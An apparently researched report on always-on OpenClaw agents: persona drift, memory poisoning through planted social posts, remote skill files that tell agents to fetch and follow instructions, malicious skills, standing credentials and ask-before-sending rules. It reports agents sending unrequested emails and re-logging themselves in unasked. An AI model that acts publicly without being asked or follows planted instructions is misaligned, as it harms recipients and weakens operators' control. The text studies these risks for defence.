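*Layered Mutability* (Tallam, 2026) tested whether an operator can undo a change in an agent's behavior by restoring its old persona file. The agent ran on GPT-4.1 mini, and its original persona was careful and open about uncertainty. Tallam swapped in a decisive persona with few caveats, then ran conversations in which users rewarded speed and confidence, and let the agent choose what to remember. A second model then scored how strongly the decisive style showed in the agent's answers to five risky questions, such as whether to approve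 a vendor contract.

The score was 2.0 with the original persona and 7.0 with the new one, whether or not the agent had built up memories. When Tallam restored the original persona but kept the memories, the score fell only to 5.4. About two-thirds of the shift survived: (5.4 − 2.0) / (7.0 − 2.0) = 0.68.

This result is a useful warning that cleaning SOUL.md may not be enough. It is weaker as evidence of drift, because the experimenter made the edit. The experiment also had no condition in which the agent kept its careful persona while users asked for speed, so the remaining decisiveness could come from the old, decisive persona or from the agent remembering what users said they wanted, which is the intended function of memory.

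An agent's manner can change without any edit to its files. *ContextEcho* (2026) gave long coding transcripts to 23 models from ten organizations and measured how far each moved from its usual assistant manner. Some moved almost at once, some after tens of steps, and one hardly moved. Summarizing the transcript didn't reliably restore that manner. The transcripts came from other models' sessions, so the study doesn't show how far all 23 would drift in their own.

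### Memory built from ordinary work

An agent presumably writes to its memory far more often than to its persona. It searches its daily logs when it needs them, and after a reset OpenClaw can add recent ones to the first turn. Depending on the settings, just before the software condenses a long transcript, a model picks out anything worth saving.

Memories can make an agent more likely to comply with harmful requests even when they are neither false nor malicious. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, had agents on seven models build up notes from harmless tasks only, then tested them on harmful requests. Every model complied more often on all three tests. On one set of harmful web tasks, GPT-4o's compliance rate rose from 37% to 50% and Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 17% to 23%. Padding the instructions to the same length without the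 notes left the rates close to their original levels, so longer prompts weren't the cause.

Zhao and colleagues trace the effect to the content of such notes, which record how the agent got things done but rarely when it was right to stop. Retrieving more notes made the effect worse, even though each note was harmless. Adding notes about refusals helped, but the agents then also refused reasonable requests.

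These weren't OpenClaw agents, and they were answering requests, so the numbers don't carry over to unprompted acts, though the imbalance in the notes might. Ines's MEMORY.md will probably fill up with emails the agent sent and problems they solved, without mentioning the forty newsletters whose mistakes the agent sensibly left alone.

*Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) found that memory could also change an agent's behavior abruptly, after a particular incident in a simulated service job. This doesn't fit well with a steady 1% decline, and an operator who checks only for slow trends could miss such a change.

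### What an agent picks up during a heartbeat

A heartbeat can bring other people's claims into memory while the operator is asleep. Zhang and colleagues, who examined the shared-session design described earlier, built their experiments around this process, which they divide into exposure, memory and behavior. For example, an agent checking email at night reads a message, apparently from a colleague, that recommends a certain version of some software. Days later the operator, who never opened the email, asks the agent to install that software, and it picks the recommended version. A filter for prompt injection would not catch the email, because it contained no hidden command.

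To test the idea without exposing other people's agents to falsehoods, the researchers built MissClaw, a private replica of Moltbook based on its open-source code. They ran five OpenClaw agents on it, all with Claude Haiku 4.5 and the same tools but different personas in SOUL.md. The planted posts covered nine cases. Some recommended software versions with known security holes, some promoted fictional financial products with a concealed weakness, and the rest cited academic papers that don't exist. After a heartbeat had exposed an agent to a post, the researchers asked it a related question as its user. Another copy of Haiku classified the agent as misled if it repeated the bad advice without flagging the risk, and people checked a sample of the classifications.

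When the question came in the same session, the misled rate reached 61% for the persona called Bold, reading posts that appeared to come from a moderator and that every commenter endorsed. The rate was 58% for Cheerful, 50% for both Curious and Wise, and only 17% for Skeptical. So a few lines in SOUL.md made a large difference to what the agent believed, or at least to what it passed on. Agreement among commenters mattered more than the moderator's authority, and anyone with several accounts can fake agreement. Web search didn't reliably help. The agents didn't always use it, and Bold did worse on the financial cases with search than without.

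The researchers then tested whether a falsehood would outlast the session. They varied how firmly the user asked the agent to save what it had learned, then started a fresh session and asked the question again. They did this first with a single planted post, then with one planted post among twenty. The table gives the results without web search, as percentages of runs.

| User's request to save | One post: saved | One post: later misled | One in twenty: saved | One in twenty: later misled |
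|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Casual hint | 27 | 18 | 9 | 4 |
| Polite request | 40 | 24 | 18 | 11 |
| Direct instruction | 64 | 42 | 13 | 7 |
| Explicit request naming MEMORY.md | 91 | 76 | 29 | 18 |

The much-quoted figures of 91% for promotion to long-term memory and 76% for influence across sessions come from the bottom row, where the agent had read one planted post and the user told it to review the whole session and save useful findings. The one-in-twenty columns are closer to ordinary browsing. They are also noisy because five agents and nine cases make only 45 combinations, so the dip at "direct instruction" amounts to about two runs. Web search cut the highest cross-session rate from 76% to 42% with a single post, and from 18% to 11% in the fuller feed.

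In the top row, where no one asked the agents to save anything, they saved none of the planted claims. An operator who never says "remember this" may be fairly safe from this route, unless the automatic saving step saves such claims anyway.

All of these rates measure advice that agents gave to their users, and the study didn't measure public posts. A false claim in MEMORY.md could also end up in a public post, since it can be in the context when the agent writes one. The study used one small model and static posts. An attacker who adapted the posts to the agent might do better, and a stronger model might be harder to fool.

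The experiments used the 24 January 2026 version of OpenClaw. In mid-February a developer proposed a fix that removes heartbeat turns ending in HEARTBEAT_OK from the session transcript, and a later update introduced it. That should remove many of the turns in which the agent read something and reported nothing. Zhang and colleagues argue that the underlying problem remains because background reading still happens in the same session as the user's conversation. The fix as they describe it doesn't cover heartbeats that end with a report. It also doesn't remove anything the agent has already copied into MEMORY.md, which stays there until the agent or its operator deletes it.

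## Shared skills that add new routines

Most of the text in SOUL.md and MEMORY.md comes from the operator, the default template or the agent, but skills bring in text from strangers. Operators install them because somebody else has already worked out how to do a job, such as posting to a particular site, and has written down the steps. Those steps sometimes include an instruction to keep repeating the job.

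### How the model chooses a skill

A skill is a folder containing a SKILL.md file. According to OpenClaw's *Skills* (July 2026), the file needs a name and a description at the top, followed by instructions in ordinary prose. The folder can also hold scripts and reference documents. Anthropic created the format and made it an open standard, so the same skill can work in many agents. Willison called the specification "deliciously tiny" and found it heavily under-specified.

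OpenClaw gives the model a list that contains only each skill's name, description and file location, so the model has to decide from these whether to open the file. Anthropic's *Extend Claude with skills* describes much the same arrangement for its coding agent.

The description is therefore a trigger written by the skill's author. Suppose Ines installs a skill described as "Use for anything to do with shop events". She asks her agent to draft a notice for Thursday's reading, and the model opens the skill, whose last step is to post the notice to the shop's accounts. With a narrower description, such as "Use when the user asks to publish an event", the model would probably have written the notice and stopped. If the list of skills outgrows its share of the prompt, OpenClaw drops the descriptions first, so the model must choose by name and location.

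An operator can prevent the model from invoking a skill by setting `disable-model-invocation` to true. The skill then stays out of the normal prompt but can still run when someone types its command. The setting is off by default.

### Instructions instead of a program

A skill describes how to reach a goal, and the model decides which tools to call as it goes along. The same skill can therefore lead to different tool calls, depending on the surrounding context, the model and the task. People often assume that a skill follows the same code each time, as a conventional program for posting to a website does, but Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026) call this a misconception in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*.

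A skill might include the step "share the summary with the people involved", which the model could reasonably interpret in different ways. During an afternoon conversation about staffing, it might send the summary to Ines's two employees. During a heartbeat, after reading a long email thread about a book fair, it might reply to all thirty people on the thread.

This looseness also makes skills useful. If a website moves a button, a script may break, while a model can often find the button again. But a skill's author can't guarantee much, because the model weighs an instruction like "always ask before posting" against the others and may not follow it. *Authoring Agent Skills* (2026) recommends putting procedures that need judgment in a skill, and requirements that must always hold in a hook, which is code that the software runs at a fixed point whatever the model produces. Scripts inside a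 skill are more predictable once they start, but the model usually decides whether to start them.

The skill format has a field for listing tools that the skill pre-approves. *Beyond Maliciousness* (Pandey, Singh and colleagues, 2026) reports that in at least one major agent, this field removes the confirmation prompts for the listed tools and leaves every other tool available, so it doesn't limit the skill's permissions, though it looks as if it does. Of the 6,061 skills with a readable header, only 770 declared anything in the field, and 59% of those understated what their contents could do.

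### ClawHub

ClawHub is OpenClaw's public directory of skills, and almost anyone can publish there. In early February, a publisher needed only a SKILL.md file and an account more than a week old, according to *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026). By May, the unofficial guide *ClawHub* listed a minimum GitHub account age of 14 days.

The directory grew very quickly in the spring, then more slowly:

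| Date in 2026 | Skills | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 3 February | 3,984, including removed ones | Beurer-Kellner and colleagues |
| 20 March | 33,399 | Xiong and Zhang |
| 22 June | 65,175 | Xiong and Zhang |
| 14 July | 68,096 | Xiong and Zhang |

The first count comes from *Technical Report* (Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues, 2026), a study by the security company Snyk, and the others come from *After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026). Yang, Ying and colleagues (2026) crawled 85,130 skills for *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs*, which appeared in November.

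Few of these listings show signs that people have looked at them closely. In June, 78% had neither a star nor a comment, and fewer than 2% had any comments. ClawHub relies mainly on automated checks, plus user reports. OpenClaw's *Security + Moderation*, from May, describes a directory that is open to publishing but can hold or hide a skill and ban its publisher.

By July, each skill's audit page combined three checks, according to OpenClaw's *Security Audits*. VirusTotal gathers verdicts from dozens of antivirus engines, NVIDIA's SkillSpector looks for threats specific to agents, and ClawHub's own ClawScan compares a skill's stated purpose with its contents. The page shows a status (usually "Pass", "Review", "Warn" or "Malicious") and, separately, a risk level based on how much power the skill would have when used as intended. Yang and colleagues also found Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard among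 ClawHub's scanners.

In June, the three scanners that Xiong and Zhang compared disagreed on 23,702 of 61,990 skills, with at least one flagging a skill that another had cleared. Two annotators also judged by hand 180 skills sampled from a pool of 276. When the results are weighted to that pool, the scanners caught between 22% and 61% of the skills that the annotators thought deserved a person's attention. The pool came from an archive made in March, so these rates don't describe the whole directory.

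Warnings are also very common. In the crawl by Yang and colleagues, 45.8% of the skills SkillSpector had assessed carried a warning against installing them. Operators who see warnings this often will probably learn to ignore them.

Some operators won't see the page because their agents install skills for them. *VeriGrey* (Zhang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the second most downloaded skill on ClawHub in March was "Find Skills", which lets an agent search the directory and add whatever it needs. If Ines installs it, she has in effect agreed to later installations that she may never hear about. By default, OpenClaw monitors the skill folders and adds any changes to the model's list of skills on the next turn. An agent with no way to post to a site could therefore gain one within half an hour, provided it also had the login.

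### One link to Moltbook

Moltbook, the social network for agents, spread through a skill. Willison (2026) quoted the skill's main parts in *Moltbook is the most interesting place on the internet right now* on 30 January, about two days after the network began spreading rapidly.

The home page gave operators a sentence to send to their agents, with a link to a skill file and an instruction to follow it. If Ines sends it, her agent opens the file and finds commands for creating a folder and downloading four files into it: the skill itself, a heartbeat file, a messaging file and a small metadata file. Other commands let the agent register an account, read posts, write posts and comments, and create new forums. After registering, the agent sends Ines a link to claim the account, and she posts a tweet to prove the agent is hers.

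The skill later includes an entry for the agent to add to its own HEARTBEAT.md, headed "Moltbook (every 4+ hours)". If at least four hours have passed since the last check, the agent should fetch the heartbeat file from Moltbook's website "and follow it", then record the time in its memory.

The model has to keep track of the four-hour interval itself, because no timer in the software enforces it. The gateway still wakes the agent every 30 minutes, and the model has to compare the recorded time with the current one. If it does this correctly, Ines's agent makes at most six checks a day, or 180 in a 30-day month. If it fails to record the time, it could check at every heartbeat, up to 48 times a day.

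A third party uploaded a version to ClawHub that checked every 30 minutes instead of every four hours, according to ClawHub's *Molt Skills* (2026), an audit dated 10 May. Either Moltbook had shortened its interval by then or the uploader had changed it. An operator who installed this copy after reading Willison's post would have got about eight times as many checks as she expected.

Ines consented twice, once with the message and once with the tweet, and she presumably knew that an agent on a social network would post. She asked the agent to register the account, and her first message arguably covers the first post too. But by the third week, the agent is making each new post because of a line in HEARTBEAT.md, a file she may never have opened. The line sets no end date or limit on the number of posts, and it doesn't require the agent to check with her again.

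An agent can post a large number of comments without anyone deciding that it should. An agent that always followed the checklist in the Moltbook experiment by Wilson and colleagues would have written three comments in each of its roughly 400 sessions, or about 1,200 in a week, because of one text file.

For some uses of Moltbook, especially by an agent with no private information, agreeing once to regular posts is arguably like subscribing to a magazine. Subscribers don't expect the publisher to ask before each issue, and a chatty post on a site full of agents does little harm. The comparison works less well for Ines because her agent is sending information out, and it writes the posts in the same session in which it handles the shop's email. A post about its recent work could mention a supplier's prices, and she has agreed to the schedule without seeing the post.

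### A file that can change after installation

Reading all four files before letting the agent go ahead helps an operator less than it seems, because the entry in HEARTBEAT.md directs the agent to the copy on Moltbook's website at every check. The agent may never use the copy that Ines read in January, which is in her skills folder.

The remote file could also replace the local ones. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues reproduced its opening from early February, in which the first task was to compare version numbers and, if there was a newer version, download the skill and heartbeat files again. An update could therefore change what the agent did at the next check and the instructions it read whenever it opened the skill in an ordinary conversation.

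Willison described the mechanism as "fetch and follow instructions from the internet every four hours" and hoped that the site's owner would never abuse it or get hacked. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues wrote that it essentially allowed Moltbook's operator to hijack a user base of 1.5 million. That number probably overstates the reach, since not every account may have an agent that is still running and checking for instructions. Neither source reported that anyone had misused the file.

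A change can matter even if it isn't hostile. Suppose the file's instruction in January is "comment if you have something to add", and in March Moltbook changes it to "comment on at least three posts" to make the site livelier. Ines's agent becomes much more talkative overnight, though she has changed nothing. If she compares this week's workspace files with last week's, she may find no difference, because the model got the new instruction from the website. She would have to find it in the transcript.

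Most people are happy for ordinary software to update itself, and its developers can test each update before shipping it. But nobody can test how a new sentence in a skill will combine with thousands of different personas, memories and logins. Snyk's report recommends that skill authors make their skills self-contained and leave updates to the directory, which would at least allow the scanners to check each new version.

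In February, 2.9% of ClawHub skills depended on remote content that could control the agent and that a reviewer couldn't verify. Another 17.7% fetched third-party material, such as web pages or forum posts. Most of those skills are probably fine, but they let outsiders add text to the model's input. Software packages raise a similar problem. Of the 2,871 skills that declared a dependency in Pandey and colleagues' summer sample, 99% had at least one without a fixed version.

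Auditors noticed the problem with Moltbook. On 13 February, the security company Socket failed a copy of the skill on another directory. In its audit, skills.sh's *moltbook* (2026), Socket called the file benign but objected to the automatic fetching and to how the file handled the account's key. ClawHub rated its own copy "Review" in May and noted that the audited package did not include the remote heartbeat file, so the auditors had not seen the text that an agent would follow.

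### Publishing by design, by accident and by malice

Moltbook's skill is designed to publish, as are many others. *Red Skills or Blue Skills?* (2026) found that producing content for social media was one of the recognizable groups among ClawHub's Chinese-language skills. Such a skill is working as intended when it posts. Problems arise when the operator and the skill's author have different ideas about how often it should post or what about, because the skill file contains the author's instructions.

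Other skills widen what an agent does without anyone intending it, as the event skill did for Ines, who wanted it only for drafting. The study by Pandey and colleagues has the best evidence on how many skills could do this. In July and August, they examined 6,309 skills from ClawHub and a second directory, SkillsMP. They used language models to read each skill and also ran nearly all of them in a sandbox. Seven in ten had at least one capability with serious consequences. Half could run shell commands, and 31% could send data over the network, which is the category closest to publishing. The models also classified 776 skills as expanding the agent's authority beyond the task.

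Of the 1,621 skills with the highest exposure scores, 1,306 showed no sign of malicious intent. The researchers also read 140 skills drawn from all those judged benign and found no hidden threats. A directory that screens only for malicious intent will therefore approve most of the high-exposure skills.

Only about one skill in twelve actually ran a shell command in the sandbox, although a single short session exercises little of what a skill can do. The researchers left out the most and least popular skills, so their percentages aren't rates for either directory. They also didn't measure how often a skill led an agent to publish something its operator hadn't asked for, which could be rare even if the capabilities are common. Still, vaguely written skills make such publishing more likely. *Inside the Skill Market* (2026), which looked at ClawHub's own ratings of software-engineering skills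 in June, concluded that many lacked clearly constrained instructions or reasonable access requirements.

Malicious skills are rarer but do more damage, mostly by stealing passwords, keys and cryptocurrency. By 5 February, investigators had traced at least 1,184 of them on ClawHub to twelve accounts, in a campaign called ClawHavoc. In the summer sample, models classified 5.4% of skills as malicious or suspicious. The share on ClawHub was 3.6% by a slightly broader measure. About a third of the skills with any threat signal across both directories were openly published as hacking tools.

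### What the new checks cover

OpenClaw and ClawHub have added many safeguards since February, mostly against malware. VirusTotal scanning can catch known malicious files, though OpenClaw warned in its announcement that "a clean scan doesn't mean a skill is safe". A longer wait for new accounts makes mass uploads slightly harder. Neither measure affects a non-malicious skill that posts six times a day.

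The audit page is more useful to an operator who reads it. ClawHub's documentation gives the example of a publishing skill, which may get "Review" and a medium risk level because it can act through somebody's account, even if it isn't malicious. Separating power from malice is sensible. But the main test is whether a skill's contents match what users would reasonably expect, so a skill described as posting every four hours passes easily if that is what it does. An accidental widening of what the agent does is more likely to show up as a mismatch, at least if the unexpected step is in the package. Neither finding stops the agent from posting once the skill is installed.

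Better malware detection could make honest publishing skills less noticeable. Yang and colleagues found that many false alarms came from scanners that flagged a sensitive operation, such as using a login, without considering whether the skill needed it. Fixing this is clearly right if the aim is to find thieves, but it also removes a warning from the page of a skill that needs a login because its job is to post. The researchers didn't test skills with legitimate aims but potentially harmful behavior, since the scanners don't treat them as a separate category. Their error rates therefore don't measure how well a scanner would warn Ines about the event skill.

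Two other changes add a check between the agent and its skills folder. The first, Skill Workshop, holds skills the agent drafts until the operator approves them. This helps with routines the agent invents but not with skills written by strangers. The second is an install policy, a command the operator can set to run before each installation or update, which is blocked if the command doesn't return a valid decision. Because the policy is code outside the model, it could stop "Find Skills" from adding anything that posts in public, if the operator can write a rule that recognizes such skills.

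The July documentation applies the install policy to skills from ClawHub, Git repositories, local folders and uploaded archives. It doesn't mention files that an agent downloads straight into its skills folder with a shell command, the method in Moltbook's January instructions. A check at installation also wouldn't catch later changes to a remote file. For the Moltbook skill, ClawHub's audit recommended limiting or disabling the recurring check and requiring the operator's approval for public posts, comments and votes, but the operator has to set up both measures herself.

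## Standing access to email, GitHub and social accounts

A skill for posting to a website is of little use until the agent can log in. Operators therefore give their agents standing credentials, which are logins or tokens the agent can use at any time without asking again. Ines connected her agent to the shop's email one afternoon so that it could follow up with the printer, and it can still use that connection at half past two in the morning.

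### How an agent gets a login

The tidiest method is OAuth, a standard that lets a program use somebody's account without having the password. Ines signs in on Google's own website, which lists the permissions, or scopes, that the software is requesting. If she agrees, Google issues an access token, which the software attaches to each request. Access tokens usually expire quickly, so services often also issue a refresh token, which the software can exchange for a new access token while she is asleep.

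An API key is a cruder way to give an agent access. The operator copies the key, a long string of characters, from a service's settings page into a configuration file, and any program that has the key can use the account. GitHub's personal access tokens work in much the same way, but they can have limited permissions and an expiry date.

Some sites try to block programs, so the operator logs in by hand and then lets the agent use the browser. OpenClaw's *Browser login* recommended this for X, formerly Twitter, in November 2026, because automated logins can trigger anti-bot defenses and get the account locked. OpenClaw gives the agent its own Chrome profile, so logging in to X there doesn't also give the agent access to the operator's bank account. Chrome can also connect an agent to the browser the operator already has open. Google's *Connect your AI agent to your personal browser with auto-connect*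 warns that the agent then has access to all the data in that profile, including cookies, which keep people logged in.

OpenClaw has relaxed its advice on passwords. The July version of its *Browser login* included the instruction "Do not give the model your credentials". By November, the agent could type credentials its owner had supplied, as long as the owner had authorized the task.

Programmers often use a command-line tool such as GitHub's gh. The operator logs in once, and gh saves a token. When the model later requests the command `gh pr create`, which opens a pull request (a proposed change to a project's code), gh adds the token, so the model can publish on GitHub without seeing the credential.

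The chat app someone uses to reach an agent can also give the agent access to their account. Ines reaches her agent through a Telegram bot, which has its own identity. If she gave the agent her WhatsApp account instead, it could message anyone from that account. OpenClaw warned about this in its May security guidance.

### Where credentials are stored and how long they last

OpenClaw's *Secrets, storage, and logs*, from September, advises operators to assume that anything in the `.openclaw` folder may contain secrets. The main configuration file may hold tokens for Telegram, Discord and Slack, while WhatsApp credentials are in a separate file. A database holds the OAuth tokens for services connected through MCP, a standard for connecting tools to language models. Each agent also has a database with its logins to model providers, which earlier versions kept in a plain JSON file. Model use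 is billed through those logins, which don't let the agent post anywhere.

OpenClaw recommends file permissions that allow only the operator's user account to read the folder. This keeps out other people who share the computer but not the agent, because without a sandbox the agent's commands normally run under the same user account as the gateway.

The GitHub tool keeps its token outside OpenClaw's folder, so deleting that folder does not log the machine out of GitHub. According to GitHub's *gh auth login*, the tool puts the token in the operating system's credential store, or in a plain text file if that fails.

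Expiry dates may not end an agent's access. OpenClaw's *OAuth* describes how the software automatically renews expired logins to model providers, and refresh tokens serve the same purpose for other services. According to *Managing your personal access tokens*, GitHub allows tokens that never expire, although it recommends setting an expiry date. GitHub also deletes tokens that nobody has used for a year, but an agent that checks GitHub every half hour keeps its token in use. A browser login lasts until the site ends the session or somebody clears the saved data.

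An agent with a saved password may be able to renew its own access. Bau Lab's *Self-Adapting AI Agents on OpenClaw* reports that when the software connecting the lab's agents to their email crashed, the agents logged in again and updated their settings "at 3 AM, without being asked". This is convenient if the operator wants the email to keep working, but it also means she can't count on an expired login to stop an agent she has forgotten about.

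### Reading, drafting and publishing

The safest useful setup for many operators would be an agent that reads everything and drafts replies but publishes nothing. Services differ in whether they allow this arrangement.

Google offers separate scopes for viewing Gmail messages (`gmail.readonly`) and sending them (`gmail.send`), so Ines could let her agent read her inbox without letting it email anybody. But the scope for managing drafts, `gmail.compose`, also covers sending, so she can't have the agent leave drafts in Gmail for her to check without also letting it send them. She could instead have it write drafts in Telegram and copy them into Gmail herself. This is safer, but she would probably stop doing it within a week.

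Google classes `gmail.send` as "sensitive" and `gmail.readonly` as "restricted", a stricter category that can require a security assessment. An app that can only read mail therefore faces tougher checks than one that can only send it. This makes sense for protecting the account holder's privacy, but sending is presumably the bigger concern for recipients, such as the newsletter editor who gets an unwanted correction from Ines's agent.

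GitHub's newer fine-grained tokens cover repositories belonging to a single user or organization. The operator can choose particular repositories and set separate read and write permissions. For example, she can let the agent push code to a private repository without letting it open pull requests. But she can't use these tokens to contribute to a public repository whose owner hasn't made her a member. An agent that proposes changes to strangers' projects therefore needs a classic token, which GitHub says gives access to all her personal repositories and all those in organizations she can access.

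The gh tool also gets broad access. Its login requires at least the `repo`, `read:org` and `gist` scopes, and the operator can't remove them, according to Arch Linux's copy of the tool's manual, *gh auth refresh*. The `repo` scope lets the agent write to repositories, and `gist` lets it publish snippets of text. An operator who installs gh so that her agent can read bug reports therefore also lets it reply to them.

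A "read-only" GitHub token may still be able to open issues in public repositories. In a GitHub community discussion, *Fine-grained PAT with "read-only" Issues permissions can still create issues*, a user reports opening an issue in an organization's public repository with a token that had only read access to issues. Another commenter had the same problem with a GitHub App, a separate way for software to connect to GitHub. That commenter's explanation is that anyone may open issues in a public repository, so GitHub doesn't apply the token's limit. These are users' reports, not GitHub's documentation, but an operator can easily test her own token.

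X's official API has long had separate permissions for reading and writing, but the browser login that OpenClaw recommends grants both. The agent can draft a post and leave it unsent, but the login also lets it publish the post.

| Access | Read without publishing | Draft without publishing |
|---|---|---|
| Gmail scopes | Yes | No |
| GitHub fine-grained token | Mostly | Yes, in a private repository |
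| GitHub's gh, normal login | No | No |
| X in a logged-in browser | No | No |

### Whose name is on the account

An operator can connect the agent to her own accounts or open new ones for it. Using her own accounts makes setup quick and gives the agent her contacts and past correspondence from the start. Recipients also know whom to complain to. But they will reasonably assume that she wrote the emails herself. If the agent insults a distributor, the distributor will hold her responsible, although a court might judge her less harshly.

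Giving an agent separate accounts protects the operator better than letting it use hers. The agent can't leak old email from a mailbox it never had access to, and she can close its account without losing her own. For agents shared by a company's staff, OpenClaw recommends separate accounts, a dedicated machine and a dedicated browser profile, and it warns against signing such an agent into anyone's personal Google or Apple account. GitHub similarly describes personal access tokens as a way to act on one's own behalf and recommends GitHub Apps for long-lived integrations, which surely include always-on agents.

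The burden falls on strangers. Someone who gets an email from an unfamiliar address, signed with a first name, can't tell from it who runs the agent or how to make it stop. The email provider may know more but is unlikely to tell somebody who is merely annoyed. The matplotlib agent also had its own GitHub account, which made its operator hard to identify.

Shapira and colleagues encouraged each of the Northeastern agents to set up its own ProtonMail account, and report that this "required significant human assistance". According to Bau Lab's page, however, the agents installed a bridge to Proton Mail, configured it and started sending email, and "Nobody told them how." Both could be true if people helped to open the accounts and the agents then installed the software. But the agents or their collaborators wrote at least the introductions on that page, so Shapira and colleagues' paper is the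 better guide to how much help the agents needed.

Once they had accounts, the agents answered routine email on their own but were supposed to refer odd or suspicious messages to their owners on Discord. Mira, one of the agents, sent enthusiastic introductions from a Proton address. The recipients were in the same lab and could ask around to find out who ran Mira, but someone at another university would have had only the address.

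An agent's separate account can still name the person who runs it. Ines could call hers "Bookshop assistant, run by Ines" and add her phone number to the signature. But neither Gmail nor OpenClaw requires this, and an operator who expects trouble has a reason to stay anonymous.

### What a sandbox protects

A sandbox is usually a container or a separate virtual machine. OpenClaw's *Sandboxing* describes it as a way to reduce the "blast radius", and it protects the operator's own files well. A mistaken delete command from the agent destroys the container's contents rather than the shop's accounting files.

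Suppose Ines goes further and rents a virtual machine that holds only OpenClaw and the login for the shop's email. One night the agent writes to the newsletter's editor and wrongly accuses her of plagiarism. The separate machine keeps Ines's laptop safe, but the editor still receives the same email that an agent on the laptop would have sent.

The Northeastern team used an arrangement much like this. Each agent ran on its own virtual machine from the hosting company Fly.io, separate from the researchers' computers, and could install software and use outside services. This separation protected the researchers' files, but not the people who received emails from the agents.

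OpenClaw's gateway stays outside the sandbox, and according to OpenClaw's *The trust boundary*, it holds the credentials and the connections to chat channels. An agent whose shell commands run in a sealed container may therefore still be able to send messages through the gateway, unless the operator has also restricted its messaging tools.

An agent's network access matters more to outsiders than limits on its file access. By default, OpenClaw's Docker containers have no network access, so a gh command inside one can't reach GitHub. This protects third parties, at least from commands run in the container, but it also stops the agent from doing most of what people want it to do online, so operators make exceptions. Bilrost, a community project for running OpenClaw in a sandbox, keeps most tools offline by default but gives web search and gh internet access, according to Bilrost's *Docker Sandbox*.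 For X, OpenClaw suggests either letting the sandboxed agent use a browser outside the sandbox or choosing to "disable sandboxing for the agent that posts updates", which also removes the protection for the operator's files.

Hiding the credential from the agent has a similar limit. Docker (2026) describes a proxy that adds the language model's API key to outgoing requests, so the agent never has the key and can't leak it. If an operator protected a GitHub token this way, the token would be harder to steal, but the agent could publish as easily as before. The proxy can also block whole websites. Blocking GitHub would protect maintainers from the agent's comments, but it would also stop the agent from reading their replies.

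Much of the security literature concentrates on data theft rather than unprompted public action. *ASTELD* (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026) describes a "lethal trifecta" of private data, untrusted content and the ability to act on outside services, which together let an attacker steal information through hidden instructions. An agent needs only the last of these to act in public without being asked. In the plagiarism example, no attacker directed the agent, and it leaked no secrets.

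Isolation does help third parties indirectly, because it limits how many accounts the agent can find. Shapira and colleagues point out that OpenClaw on a personal computer can by default access all the credentials and services there. On a separate machine, it has only the logins its operator chose to put there. OpenClaw's cloud workers, which do coding jobs on temporary machines, hold no standing GitHub credential, and their credentials for contacting the gateway expire after ten minutes. A sandbox doesn't provide this protection for accounts whose logins are stored inside it.

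### What consent to a service leaves open

When Ines clicked "Allow" on Google's website, she gave the agent permission to send email from the shop's account. She couldn't limit who it wrote to, what it wrote about or how long the permission lasted, because the scope has no settings for these. Gmail sends the reminder to the printer, the acceptance of a late delivery and the correction to the newsletter in the same way, because each request comes with a valid token.

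Auth0, a company that sells login services, objects that OpenClaw's skills come with no permission declarations, scoped tokens or consent screen. It contrasts them with phone apps, which must ask before using the camera and don't get access to the microphone as well. The complaint is fair, and narrower permissions would limit what a malicious skill could steal. But Ines's problem would remain even if every skill had a perfect consent screen, because she does want the agent to send email, just not that email.

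The permission also stays the same while her wishes change. She may want quick replies to suppliers before Christmas and none in January, when she is arguing with one of them about an invoice. The Northeastern team spent days refining an instruction to answer email "when appropriate", and the agent could send mail throughout. A better scope wouldn't have helped, because they struggled to say which replies they wanted.

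Employers manage with this kind of general consent. A new assistant at the bookshop gets the email password on the first day, without a list of permitted emails, because the assistant can guess what Ines would want and asks when unsure. Models are getting better at this, and the comparison may already be reasonable for routine supplier email. But Shapira and colleagues judged that their agents, which ran on models from early 2026, couldn't reliably recognize when a task was beyond them or when to defer to their owners. Ines wouldn't give a new assistant with those limits the email password on the first day.

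Some permissions depend on the user being there. Google has a scope that lets a Gmail add-on send email only "when you interact with the add-on", and OpenClaw advises connecting an agent to the operator's everyday browser only when she is at the computer to approve it. These arrangements don't suit an agent meant to work overnight, which would need an approval gate on outgoing email. Ines can revoke the token in the morning, but that won't recall an email the agent has already sent to the editor.

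## Asking before publishing, as a written rule and as an enforced check

Ines can't take back an email her agent has sent, so a useful check has to come before sending. She can write an instruction to ask first, which the model reads along with the rest of its context, or she can have the software hold the email until she allows it. OpenClaw supports both. Its workspace template comes with a written instruction, which was reworded during 2026, but the software check is off unless the operator turns it on.

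### The rule before and after the summer

Under an early version of OpenClaw's *AGENTS.md*, the agent could read files, search the web, check calendars and work in its own folder without asking. It had to ask before sending emails, tweets or public posts, doing "anything that leaves the machine", or doing anything it was uncertain about. The project had this rule by 6 January, the date on one copy of OpenClaw's *AGENTS.md* (2026).

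The version of 25 November sorts actions by whether the user asked for them. Under OpenClaw's *AGENTS.md template*, the agent may freely do anything the user requested, including sending emails and publishing posts. It should ask first only about "public or outbound actions the user did not request". OpenClaw rewrote several neighboring rules in the same way:

| Action | Early 2026 | November 2026 |
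|---|---|---|
| A post the operator asked for | Ask first | Go ahead |
| A post nobody asked for | Ask first | Ask first |
| Anything the agent is unsure about | Ask first | No general rule |
| A destructive command | Ask first | Confirm if the user didn't ask for it |
| Passing on private data | Never | Only to people and services the user asked for |
| Pushing its own commits | Go ahead | Go ahead |

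OpenClaw changed the rule between 7 July, when its documentation site still had the old one, and 12 October, when OpenClaw had the new one. OpenClaw's *v2026.8.1* (2026), released in that period, lists a related edit that moved notes about local tools into AGENTS.md, so the developers were reworking the template anyway.

The template gives no reason for the new permission rule, but one is easy to guess. Read literally, the old rule required the agent to ask whether it could email the printer even when Ines had written "email the printer". Models presumably skipped that pointless question most of the time, and a model that has to ignore a rule several times a day may be less likely to follow it when it matters.

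OpenClaw's new wording improves the rule for requested acts by making it clearer, though it was already easy to apply there. It changes nothing for uninstructed acts, such as the correction to the newsletter, because both versions require the agent to ask. For covered acts, where the rule was hard to apply, the new wording is vaguer. Under the old rule, Ines's agent should have asked before accepting the distributor's new delivery date, because the email left the machine. The new rule, like the reworded line in SOUL.md, leaves the model to decide whether her general instruction counts as a request.

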